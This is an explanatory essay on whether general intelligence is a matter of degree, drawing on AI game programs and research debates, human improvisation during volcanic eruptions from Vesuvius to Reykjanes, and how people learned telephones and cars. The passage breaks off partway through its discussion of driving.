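# Is general intelligence a matter of degree? What human responses to new situations show

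## What does it mean to call an intelligence general?

General intelligence is the ability to deal with a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones that a mind must first learn to handle. Humans are the standard example. People fly aircraft and prove theorems, although nobody did either for nearly all of human history. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the term, but they disagree about what the ability consists of and whether it is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree.

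Some game-playing programs are more general than others. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the human world champion. It scored positions by features that experts had chosen by hand and searched through a vast number of possible continuations. Nearly all of that work was specific to chess, and Deep Blue could not even play checkers, a simpler game.

The company DeepMind took a different route with AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and with AlphaGo's successors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applies a version of the Go method to chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. AlphaZero starts with only the rules of a game. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program plays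 against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Training brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of their 100 games.

A later program, MuZero, was not even given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned its own model of each game, which predicted only what is needed for planning: the reward, the best move and the likely outcome. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

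*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this history to argue that generality has degrees. None of these programs could drive to a shop and buy milk, yet AlphaZero's method was clearly more general than Deep Blue. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that mastered chess could not play Go. The gain in generality was in the learning method, since each trained copy was about as narrow as Deep Blue.

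### Doing and learning

A mind's existing skills are a poor guide to how general it is. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends asking how much a mind learns instead of how much it knows. In people, the two usually go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it and can probably learn a good deal else. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this inference fails for machines. Engineers can write a skill into a program by hand or train the program with huge amounts of practice, and in either case the skill is weak evidence of what else the program could learn.

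Learning comes in different kinds. The website's essay compares two imaginary people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, such as left on Third Street, left again at the second stoplight, then two more blocks to the hardware store. Beth studies a map of the town. Alice may well be quicker on her usual trips, since Beth has to plan hers. But Alice will struggle when she has to go somewhere new without directions, while Beth can work out a route, avoid rush-hour traffic, or even use what she knows to lay out the streets of another town.

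In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned records of Manhattan taxi rides into turn-by-turn directions and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next direction. The models gave a valid turn nearly every time and usually found the shortest path between two intersections. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it had streets at physically impossible angles and flyovers above other streets. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

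These models were trained only on taxi routes, so the result does not apply to the large AI systems of 2026. But the difficulty of telling Alice from Beth by watching ordinary trips also arises elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues illustrate it with a toy game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. Because the columns are rarely full, a program that picks them at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, and only unusual positions will show that it has no information about the board.

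In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew a similar distinction between two ways of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and other AI systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. Ngo compared this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to fit to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can handle new tasks with little or no specific training because it draws on what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example was GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks without being trained on them. Humans are another example, since evolution and childhood prepared them on tasks quite unlike most paid work. Ngo thought that a job such as running a company would need this approach, because it depends on so much context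 that nobody could collect enough examples to train for it directly.

Ngo regarded the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, because the way people divide up tasks is partly arbitrary. AlphaZero, for example, trained by playing against itself and could then play human opponents, whose style is different. Someone who counts these as one task will say that it did what it had trained for, while someone who counts them as two will say that it generalised, though not very far.

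### General, universal and human-level

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as success across all computable environments. Humans fall far short of this ideal. Chollet notes that people are good at packing flat shapes together, much worse at packing solid ones, and effectively helpless in four dimensions. They are also good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, going to the farthest point each time. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which can run, swim and climb Everest, far beyond what it evolved for, but would be useless on the surface of Venus.

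The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported a public dispute in December 2025 over whether people have general intelligence. LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, said that general intelligence does not exist, and that humans are specialists with an illusion of generality. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that brains are extremely general and can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argued that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, whatever they could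 do with unlimited resources.

Much of this dispute is about what to compare humans with. Humans are specialists relative to the set of all possible problems, but remarkably general compared with mice or Deep Blue. These statements can both be true, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves grant that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. However, no choice of comparison settles Hassabis's claim about what a brain could learn with enough time and memory.

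A mind could be general without performing at a human level. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, imagine an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things. Not everyone would call that general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, require depth as well as breadth, meaning strong performance within many domains. But they do not require a general intelligence to be perfect, universal, human-like or superhuman, as Johnson explains in a University of California article on their work.

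The phrase "general intelligence" has an older use in psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. The factor describes differences among people. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, *g* is a feature of the population that took the tests and does not measure how general any one person's intelligence is. Test designers even leave out questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, because those reveal no differences, so the tests don't measure abilities that all humans share.

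If everyone in a town had exactly the same abilities, their test scores would not differ and a statistician could not extract *g*, yet each of them could still learn to drive, cook or keep accounts. Conversely, if a group of chess programs were tested on openings, tactics and endgames, the stronger programs might well do better on all three. Their scores would then yield a clear common factor, even though the programs can only play chess.

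### New to whom?

If generality includes coping with the unfamiliar, it matters to whom a situation is unfamiliar. For machines, Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developer. The human counterpart of the developer is evolution, so a situation can be new to a person without being new to the species. Culture also gives people solutions that they neither worked out themselves nor inherited genetically. *Novelty* is then the distance between a situation and what an individual, a culture or a species has met before, and these three distances can differ greatly.

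| Situation | For the individual | For the culture | For the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volcanic eruption | New to most people who face one | Familiar where people remember or have recorded earlier eruptions; new where the volcano has been quiet for longer than that | Not new, since volcanoes are older than humanity, though many lines of ancestors may never have seen one erupt |
| A telephone | New at first use | New in the 1870s, familiar now | New, since a century and a half leaves little time for evolution to respond |
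| A mathematical proof | New to each student | Familiar for a textbook theorem; new for one that nobody has proved | New, since formal proof is only a few thousand years old |

These cases support different conclusions. Someone who runs from an eruption may be acting on an inherited fear of loud noise and fire. A student who follows a textbook proof can rely on a teacher and two thousand years of other people's work. The first users of the telephone are better evidence of generality because they had no instinct or tradition to guide them, although even they knew how to hold a conversation. Situations differ in how new they are, and very few are new in every respect.

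### What could come in degrees

Minds can vary in degree in at least four ways, two of which are generality and capability. *Generality*, in the strict sense, is the range of tasks and environments a mind can deal with, including ones it must first learn. *Capability* is how difficult a task it can manage. Deep Blue was highly capable at chess but had almost no generality. An assistant that could do a wide range of tasks, but only simple ones, would be general without being very capable.

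Chollet defines intelligence in terms of *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. MuZero is less impressive by this measure than by its scores. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested two versions, and even the one that used less data needed 200 million frames of play per game, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at the console's sixty frames a second.

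*Transfer* is the use of a skill or idea from one situation to deal with a different one. It can cover a short distance, as when Beth uses her map to get around a closed road, or a longer one, as when she uses it to plan the streets of another town. Alice might learn any single route faster than Beth does and still transfer almost nothing.

There is some reason to expect these quantities to rise together. In Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ngo described three angles on generality that he thought were connected: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. In a narrow domain, a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb. When environments are varied, tasks are long or data are scarce, those rules are not enough, and the system has to draw more from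 less information. This argument for a link is plausible but loose, and AlphaZero shows that a system can become very capable while each trained player remains confined to one game.

On the degree view, minds can be more or less general, and no single line separates general minds from the rest. In Chollet's version, general intelligence is a spectrum that depends on how broad a mind's scope is, how efficiently it learns and how hard the generalisations are.

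On the threshold view, a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, and gaining it changes how the mind works. In *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) attributes this sharp divide to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

Some positions include both degrees and thresholds. If Anyone Builds It's *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* offers a guess that machine intelligence has threshold effects, although the same website describes generality as a matter of degree. The two claims are compatible if a gradual rise in some underlying quantity can suddenly change what a mind can do.

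## What do people do when a volcano erupts and none of them has seen it happen before?

Eruptions sometimes reach towns where nobody has lived through one before. No researcher could run this as an experiment, but it has happened often, and witnesses and archaeologists have recorded some of what people did. Fleeing may be instinctive, so what people do when they can't run, or when running isn't enough, is better evidence of general intelligence. This includes which old skills they use, what they work out on the spot, and what they get wrong.

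### Vesuvius, AD 79

Vesuvius had been quiet for centuries before it erupted in AD 79. The main witness is Pliny the Younger, who was seventeen and staying across the bay at Misenum. Years later he described the eruption in two letters to the historian Tacitus (*Letters* 6.16 and 6.20). Tremors over the preceding several days had caused little alarm because earthquakes were common in the region.

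His uncle, Pliny the Elder, commanded the fleet at Misenum and had written an encyclopedia of the natural world. He sailed across the bay, partly to rescue people and partly out of curiosity, and spent the night at Stabiae in the villa of his friend Pomponianus. While he slept, ash and pumice, a light volcanic stone, piled up in the courtyard outside his room. If he had stayed there much longer, he could not have got out.

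The household then had to choose between staying indoors, where the swaying walls might fall on them, and going outside, where stones were coming down. They talked it over, decided that the stones were the lesser danger, and went out with pillows tied to their heads. According to Pliny, they all came to the same decision, but his uncle weighed one reason against another while the rest made "a choice of fears". The commentary *Translating Pliny’s letters about Vesuvius, pt. 8. The Smell of Sulfur* (2013) puts them on the shore at about six in the morning, well over twelve hours after the eruption began.

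The pillows are a modest example of transfer. Nobody had made them for this purpose, but everyone in the villa knew that soft things cushion a blow. They could also see the stones falling and judge their weight, so they knew what problem to solve.

Pyroclastic currents, which are fast clouds of hot gas and ash that run along the ground, killed most of the people who had stayed near Vesuvius. From 1980 onwards, archaeologists at Herculaneum uncovered the skeletons of some 300 people on the old beach and in the vaulted boat sheds behind it. Many had brought their valuables, and they had probably gone to the shore hoping to leave by sea. The stone vaults were a sensible place to shelter from falling stones, but they gave no protection from the heat. These people may have reasoned as well as the household at Stabiae, but they didn't know about pyroclastic currents, and nobody nearby could have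 told them.

### Saint-Pierre, 1902

People in Saint-Pierre, then the largest town on the Caribbean island of Martinique, had some experience of their volcano, Mont Pelée. An eruption in 1851 had dusted the town with ash and done little harm. In April 1902 the volcano began to give off sulphurous fumes and ash again, and on 5 May a torrent of mud buried a sugar works north of the town. The governor appointed a commission, which concluded that the town was safe because the valleys between the crater and Saint-Pierre would carry any flow to the sea. Some residents left, but people from the countryside came in for safety. On the morning of 8 May a pyroclastic current crossed the ridges and killed about 28,000 people within minutes. Only a handful of people in the town survived, including a prisoner in a thick-walled cell.

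The commission's argument was reasonable for lava or mud, which follow valleys. Its members applied what they knew about these flows to a kind that scientists had not yet described properly. Transfer can therefore do harm when a new situation looks like an old one. The memory of 1851 may have made matters worse by giving the town more reason to expect a mild eruption.

Sociologists who study disasters, among them Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, have found that people seldom act on a warning at once. They look outside, ask their neighbours and wait for a second source to confirm it, which researchers call milling. Pliny's account fits this pattern, with nobody acting on several days of tremors and a night spent at the villa.

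Waiting can be reasonable, because leaving disrupts people's lives and many warnings turn out to be false alarms. When La Soufrière, a volcano on the nearby island of Guadeloupe, showed signs of unrest in 1976, the authorities moved more than 70,000 people out of their homes for months, but the great eruption they feared never came. Milling is a reasonable way to deal with uncertain news when there is time, but it doesn't protect people when the first unmistakable sign of danger is also what kills them.

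### Heimaey, 1973

On 23 January 1973 a fissure opened at the edge of the only town on Heimaey, an island off the south coast of Iceland. The fishing fleet was in harbour because of a storm, and within hours boats had carried nearly all of the roughly 5,300 islanders to the mainland. The people who stayed behind, or came to help, put out fires and shovelled ash off roofs. They soon saw that the greater danger was lava, which threatened to close the harbour that the town's fishing depended on.

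These people had seen eruptions before. Ten years earlier they had watched the island of Surtsey rise out of the sea nearby. But nobody had ever stopped a large lava flow. The physicist Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson, who advised on the attempt, collected the few precedents. His *Lava Cooling* cites the clergyman Jón Steingrímsson, who noticed in 1783 that water from nearby streams had "suffocated" an advancing flow. Around 1960, people in Hawaii sprayed the edge of a flow on a small scale and thought it helped. A team set out to test the idea on Surtsey, but bad weather forced it back, and a later, smaller trial gave no reliable result.

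Firemen began spraying seawater on the edge of the lava 15 days into the eruption. *Lava-Cooling Operations During the 1973 Eruption of Eldfell Volcano, Heimaey, Vestmannaeyjar, Iceland*, the US Geological Survey's English edition of the Icelandic accounts, contains Sigurgeirsson's history of what followed, including many failures. Bulldozers built ramparts in front of the town, and for more than a month crews pumped up to 100 litres a second onto a lava front 500 metres long. Most of the cooling comes from water turning to steam, but most of the water ran off before it evaporated. The front grew to 20 metres high, and the pumps were too weak to send water over the top. The effort made no difference in the end, because another stream of lava came in along the side.

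The crews had more success at the harbour entrance, after changing methods several times. Boats, fire engines and a dredger called the *Sandey* first sprayed the lava from the sea and the breakwater, but most of that water also ran back into the sea, so the crews decided to lay a pipe on top of the flow, about 200 metres behind its edge. To do so, they drove a bulldozer onto lava that was still moving and red-hot below the surface, probably for the first time anywhere. A layer of ash and cinders insulated the machine from the heat. The steel pipes kept breaking as the lava shifted, and steam hid the work from the crews. After 15 days and almost half a million cubic metres of seawater, a solid barrier had formed across the end of the flow, which had stopped about 100 metres short of blocking the entrance.

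Two months into the eruption, lava entered the eastern part of the town faster than anyone could respond and covered about a fifth of the town. The rampart there had reached 12 metres, but the lava was twice as high. The engineers now knew they needed far more water at far higher pressure. About 50 large pumps arrived by air from the United States. Together they could deliver up to 1,000 litres a second and raise the water as much as 100 metres.

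The crews also discovered that plastic pipes, which melted on hot lava when empty, withstood the heat when full of water. Plastic pipes were easier to drag into place than steel ones, and they did not break when the lava moved.

### Did the pumps save the harbour?

A kilogram of water absorbs about 630 kilocalories when it warms from 10°C and boils away. A kilogram of lava gives off about 380 kilocalories as it solidifies and cools to 100°C. Sigurgeirsson therefore calculated that each kilogram of water could cool about 1.7 kilograms of lava. Since lava is denser than water, each cubic metre of water could cool about 0.7 cubic metres of lava.

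A jet of 100 litres a second should therefore solidify about one metre of lava a day over an area of 6,000 square metres. Boreholes supported this estimate. Where crews had poured on water for about two weeks, the solid layer was 13 to 15 metres thick, while a hole drilled in an uncooled part of the flow struck molten lava at five metres. Without water, the rock would have taken about a hundred times as long to cool to the same depth. The cooling was so fast because seawater had seeped down into the lava, as salt deposits in the cracks showed.

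By the time pumping ended on 10 July, crews had used about 6 million cubic metres of seawater, enough by this calculation to solidify about 4 million cubic metres of lava. The volcano had produced about 250 million cubic metres of material, so the water could have solidified less than 2 per cent of it. Even that small share could matter, because a fairly thin wall of solid lava in the right place can hold back a great deal of liquid lava.

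The effect of the pumps is harder to judge. Sigurgeirsson thought the tongue of lava at the harbour would have spread further without them and might have kept moving for another month. He was less sure about the flow towards the town. It stopped "probably from the effect of cooling", he wrote in the account that USGS published, but the supply of lava from the crater stopped at about the same time. Pressure then built up, and on Easter Sunday, 22 April, the lava broke out to the east, away from the town. A break to the west had seemed about equally likely, and it could have buried the town centre and filled the harbour. Cooling may have strengthened the western side, or the islanders may have been lucky.

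Cooling clearly worked where crews could deliver enough water. The larger claim, that it saved the harbour, is plausible, but nobody could observe what would have happened without cooling.

The response on Heimaey depended more on many people adapting what they already knew than on sudden insight. Firemen knew about hoses, the dredger's crew about pumping, and drivers about moving earth. The sociologist Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied how organisations in New York improvised after the attacks of 11 September 2001, distinguished between rebuilding a lost capacity, adapting an existing one, and creating something new. Most of the work on Heimaey was adaptation. Laying pipes across a moving lava flow came closest to creating something new, but even that combined a familiar machine, a familiar pipe and a guess about how much weight the crust would bear.

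### Reykjanes since 2023

Icelanders have since had a chance to use what they learned. The Reykjanes peninsula, in the south-west, had been quiet for nearly 800 years when eruptions resumed in 2021. On 10 November 2023 magma spread underground along a line about 15 kilometres long, which passed beneath the fishing town of Grindavík. Veðurstofa Íslands' *Þrjú ár frá upphafi eldsumbrota við Sundhnúksgígaröðina* (2026), a review by the country's meteorological office, reports more than 2,000 earthquakes that day. The ground sank by as much as 1.3 metres, and the authorities evacuated the town.

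The first of nine eruptions along the nearby Sundhnúkur crater row began on 18 December 2023. By then crews were building earth barriers around Svartsengi, a geothermal power station that supplies the area with heat and electricity. They later extended the work to Grindavík. On 14 January 2024 a barrier turned most of the lava away from the town, but a second fissure opened on the town's side of the barrier and lava destroyed three houses. In June 2024 firefighters sprayed water on lava creeping over a barrier at Svartsengi, much as their predecessors had on Heimaey.

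This time people had far less to invent. Engineers had tested barriers in an uninhabited valley in 2021, and they could simulate where lava would flow before choosing where to build. Most of the remaining surprises came from underground. A barrier doesn't protect against a fissure that opens behind it or against the cracks that the earthquakes left under the streets, one of which killed a workman in January 2024.

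Some people have gone back. Iceland Review's *Surtur Is Satisfied—for Now* (2026) reported in August that Grindavík's preschool had reopened and that primary classes would follow. Iceland Review's *Revised Grindavík Risk Assessment Allows Next Recovery Steps* (2026) reported that a revised assessment in September found permanent residence and schooling could be acceptable as long as safety conditions and protective measures stayed in place. Þórisdóttir's *Eldgos áfram líklegasta sviðsmyndin en óljóst hvenær það yrði* (2026) reported that the town's official hazard rating came down at the end of that month, after repairs to the cracks, but remained "considerable".

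The volcano has not become safer. In *Situation on the Reykjanes Peninsula* (2026), the Icelandic Meteorological Office estimated in August that about 29 million cubic metres of magma had gathered under Svartsengi since the start of the last eruption, in July 2025. By the end of October, much more magma had gathered than before earlier eruptions, and Sæmundsdóttir (2026), in *Kvikumagnið undir Svartsengi orðið mun meira en áður*, reported that scientists were watching the area more closely because people were back in the town. According to the Veðurstofa Íslands review of 24 November, the most likely outcome is a new movement of magma, which could lead to a tenth eruption.

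Warning times for past eruptions there ranged from about 20 minutes to just over four hours. The Icelandic Meteorological Office says the timing of the next eruption becomes more uncertain the longer the wait. Scientists have learned from nine eruptions where magma collects and where it is likely to come out, but not when it will. The residents' safety therefore depends on leaving quickly, as it did on Heimaey in 1973.

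### Toba, about 74,000 years ago

All of these people had boats, tools and some written records. Archaeologists have also studied how people with much less coped when Toba, a volcano on Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago. It was probably the largest eruption humans have ever witnessed, and some researchers have argued that it caused a "volcanic winter" that nearly wiped out our species.

*Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption* (Smith, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) reports microscopic glass from Toba at Pinnacle Point and Vleesbaai, two sites on the South African coast about 9,000 kilometres from the volcano. The glass marks a single moment, so it can be used to separate life just before the eruption from life just after it. The team also dated the sand by measuring how long its grains had lain in the dark, but those individual dates had errors of around 5,000 years,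 far too large to make that distinction.

At Pinnacle Point the team had mapped more than 400,000 finds to the nearest millimetre, so it could compare the layers above and below the glass. People kept using the rock shelter without a break, and then used it more intensively. Soon afterwards they were regularly heating stone to make it easier to work and producing small, finely made stone tools, a technology that lasted for thousands of years.

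The match with Toba is good but is based on very little material. The sediment held fewer than five shards per gram, and only three from Pinnacle Point could be fully analysed for their main elements. Their chemistry differed slightly from Toba's, probably because they had altered in the ground, while the Vleesbaai shards matched almost perfectly. More seriously, a few years of hunger could easily leave no trace in layers that built up over centuries. Smith and colleagues also pointed out that the coast was unusually rich in food and may have been a refuge, so people could have suffered much more elsewhere.

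### Fish in the dry season

UT Austin News' *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa* (2024) reports how John Kappelman and colleagues studied Shinfa-Metema 1, a site beside a tributary of the Blue Nile in north-western Ethiopia. People probably lived there for only five to ten years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Stone Age People Survived a Supervolcano Eruption by Adapting to Dry Periods*. The team dated ostrich eggshells from the site to about 74,000 years ago and found volcanic glass from Toba in the middle of the occupied layers. Chemical traces in the eggshells and in animal teeth indicated long dry seasons.

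The people of Shinfa-Metema hunted antelope, monkeys and other animals, and they cooked with fire. Small triangular stone points suggest that they also had bows and arrows, which would make the points the oldest known arrowheads. After the volcanic glass appears, they caught almost four times as much fish, Kappelman told CNN (*One of the largest eruptions in Earth’s history*). Later the rains and the mammals came back, and fish bones became rare again, Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times.

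According to UT Austin News, the eruption lengthened the dry season. The river shrank to a string of waterholes, where people could catch trapped fish without special equipment. They already ate fish in ordinary dry seasons, so they did not have to invent fishing. They relied on it more heavily, then went back to hunting when that became worthwhile again. The volcano was more than 4,000 miles away, so people at the river experienced the eruption only as a bad drought.

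The severity of the Toba eruption's effects is now in doubt. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. The mud settles in yearly layers, dark in the wet season and light in the dry season, when cooler water and stronger winds stir up the lake and microscopic algae bloom. Just above a 0.3-millimetre film of volcanic glass from Toba, an unusually thick light layer followed by a weak dark one suggests a cool, dry year. By the third year, the lake had returned to roughly normal conditions.

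Park and colleagues estimated the cooling indirectly. A drop of more than about 2°C would have mixed the whole lake and destroyed its fine layers, but the layers survived throughout the 450 years the team examined. The changes after Toba covered only about a quarter of the range measured over that period. The team concludes that the eruption cooled the region by less than 1°C, with about 0.5°C as the best estimate of the maximum, and that the drought lasted less than two years. They think the eruption is unlikely to have had much effect on people in Africa.

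Lake Chala is about 1,800 kilometres south of Shinfa-Metema, so conditions at Shinfa-Metema could have been harsher than at the lake. But if the lake's mud is a fair guide, the people in Ethiopia and South Africa faced milder conditions than the size of the eruption suggests. That would strengthen the evidence against a near-extinction but weaken the evidence that people were remarkably adaptable.

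People in parts of India, where the ash fell thickly, may have faced a harder test. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people were there both before and after the eruption. Co-author Michael Petraglia told The Spokesman-Review (*A supervolcano erupted 74,000 years ago*) that the finds from India, South Africa and Ethiopia contradict the idea that Toba almost drove humans to extinction.

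People in south-east Arabia may have fared worse. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* reports a gap in the traces of settlement there between about 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it. The local population may have died out. The Toba eruption is one possible cause, but the gap begins thousands of years before the eruption, and the climate was already hostile.

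### Second chances

Time made a large difference in these cases, mainly because it let people try again. On Heimaey, crews could fail for a month along one stretch of lava, notice that the water was running off, and change their method. At Shinfa-Metema, a family that came home without meat could go to the waterhole the next day. Nobody in Herculaneum or Saint-Pierre got a second attempt. Much of the coping here looks like ordinary trial and error, which works only when people survive their errors, although some theorists think human intelligence evolved to deal with rare emergencies.

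Prior knowledge also mattered, though having some was not always better than having none. Icelanders in 2023 could draw on the experience of Heimaey, so they relied less on improvisation and more on shared knowledge. People in Saint-Pierre remembered an earlier eruption that had been harmless. People in Saint-Pierre and on Heimaey presumably had much the same capacity to learn, so the difference between 28,000 deaths and a saved harbour does not measure how general their intelligence was.

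The cases people hear about are also biased toward successes. A household that tied on pillows and died under a collapsing roof would have left no letter. Archaeologists can study a camp where people changed their diet and carried on, but a group that failed to adapt leaves no later remains, and drought, migration or poor preservation could explain that gap equally well. A list of successful responses will therefore make humans look more adaptable than they are.

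Even without that bias, the range of problems is fairly narrow. In an eruption, people face falling stones, heat, bad air, blocked harbours and scarce food. Humans had long known how to shelter, flee, move earth and look for other things to eat. Coping with these problems shows that people can recombine old skills under pressure, sometimes very quickly, but it cannot show that there is no limit to what they could learn. They would be just as likely to cope if generality were a matter of degree as if humans had crossed a threshold.

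## How do people learn telephones, cars and abstract mathematics, which no ancestor had?

Telephones, cars and algebra are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them directly, as it could for falling stones and food shortages. Yet almost anyone can learn to use a telephone, hundreds of millions of people drive, and children all over the world learn algebra in school. People get part of each skill from older abilities and learn the rest, which may take a few minutes or many years.

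### The telephone

A telephone caller mostly needs the skills of ordinary conversation. In 2009 the linguist Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed the pauses between questions and answers in ten languages, from Danish to the Mayan language Tzeltal, and found an average of about a fifth of a second. People need longer than that to prepare even one word, so a listener must predict from the speaker's words and intonation when the turn will end, and start planning a reply before it does. People can do this by ear, so they can also do it over the telephone.

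Callers can't see each other, though, so they have to begin a conversation without a glance or a wave. In 1968 the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff published a study of about 500 calls to and from an American police department. In all but one, the person who picked up the telephone spoke first. Schegloff compared the ring to calling someone's name across a room, which people normally answer before anything else happens. So people opened telephone calls with a pattern they already used in person. In the one exception, the person who picked up said nothing, so the caller said "Hello", in effect calling a second time.

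Telephone companies still thought their customers needed a lot of teaching. Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2023) quotes an 1896 Canadian notice that told users to bring the receiver up against the ear so that the lobe folded into it like a cushion. A Californian company advised customers to keep their moustaches out of the mouthpiece. Bad manners were also a problem. The winner of a 1910 Bell essay contest objected to people who blurted out "Hello!" without saying who was calling, and some companies cut off customers who swore.

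The dial was a bigger change. Until then, a caller lifted the receiver and asked an operator for a number. In 1924, customers in Montreal and Toronto had to learn how to turn the dial, how to find a number in the directory and what the various tones meant, according to BCE, the parent company of Bell Canada. American customers could watch *How to Use the Dial Phone* (1927), a seven-minute film that the telephone company made for Fresno, California. The film warned against mistakes such as dialling before picking up the receiver and stopping before the end of the number, according to The Public Domain Review's *How to use the Dial Telephone (1927)* (2015).

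By the end of 1928, more than 3.1 million telephones in the Bell System, about a fifth of the total, were on dial exchanges. The Bell Telephone Quarterly, the company's magazine, described in April 1929 how the company prepared an area for the change. In many cases an employee visited every customer, explained the dial and stayed until the customer had made some practice calls. One man rang the operator minutes after his exchange switched over at midnight to report that he had burned his old directory as instructed and to ask whether he could go to bed.

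*Disciplining Telephone Users*, a history paper covering 1880 to 1920, argues that telephone talk was "neither intuitive nor self-explanatory". That is true of the equipment and the etiquette, but how much telephone companies trained callers is a poor measure of how hard the telephone was to learn. The paper notes that slow or muddled callers cost the companies money, so they had reason to train people beyond what a successful call required. They taught people how to hold the receiver, what to say first and how to dial, but did not have to teach anyone how to follow a sentence or when to reply.

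People also found uses that the companies had not intended. In *America Calling* (1992), the sociologist Claude Fischer showed that the industry sold the telephone for decades as a practical tool for business and household errands. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one manager surveyed calls in 1909 and classed 30 per cent of them as "idle gossip", with an average length of seven and a half minutes. Companies did not begin to advertise the telephone as a way to keep up with friends until the 1920s. Fischer told WNYC Studios that one new AT&T executive compared the old policy to a car industry telling customers not to drive on Sundays. According to Reed's *Book Review* (2000), the main theme of *America Calling* is that users ultimately decide what a technology is for. Some American ranchers also used their barbed-wire fences as telephone lines.

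Americans were slow to adopt the telephone, but money explains this much better than any difficulty in learning to use it. About 37 per cent of American households had one in 1940, fewer than in 1929, because many families gave theirs up during the Depression. Although the telephone was entirely new to the species, people had to extend their existing skills only slightly to use it.

### The car

A driver has to judge motion at speeds that no human ancestor reached on foot. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee pointed out that the eye receives a simple signal that works at any speed. If a driver is closing at speed *v* on a car of width *w* at distance *D*, the car takes up an angle of roughly *w/D* in the driver's view, and that angle grows at a rate of *wv/D²*. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives *D/v*, the time left before a collision, so the driver doesn't need to know the distance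 or the speed. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide and 45 metres away takes up an angle of 0.04 radians. At a closing speed of 15 metres a second, that angle grows by about 0.013 radians a second, so the collision is three seconds away.

Lee and Paul Reddish later found that gannets, seabirds that dive for fish, fold their wings at moments that fit the same rule. If people share this ability, they already have part of what driving requires. But they don't rely on it alone. They tend to judge that a small vehicle will arrive later than a large one, even when both will arrive at the same time, which may help explain why drivers pull out in front of motorcycles.

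Controlling the car takes more practice, and drivers often can't describe what they have learned. In 2002 Guy Wallis and colleagues asked experienced drivers to change lanes in a simulator without a view of the road. To move one lane to the right, a driver has to turn the wheel right and back to the centre, which leaves the car pointing to the right. The driver then has to turn the wheel left and back to the centre to straighten out. Without the view, the drivers consistently left out the turn to the left, and would have driven off the road. With the view, they changed lanes without difficulty. They had learned to correct the car's path by sight, but didn't have an accurate picture of how the wheel moves the car. A good driver may know steering more as Alice, in the earlier example of two newcomers to a town, knows her routes than as Beth knows her map.

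Drivers also have to predict what other people will do. Pedestrians in crowds do this by watching faces and bodies, but a driver often sees only a vehicle and must rely on its position, speed and lights, and on the rules of the road. Beginners are poor at this. Ronald Mourant and Thomas Rockwell recorded drivers' eye movements in 1972 and found that novices looked at the road closer to the car and checked their mirrors less often than experienced drivers did.

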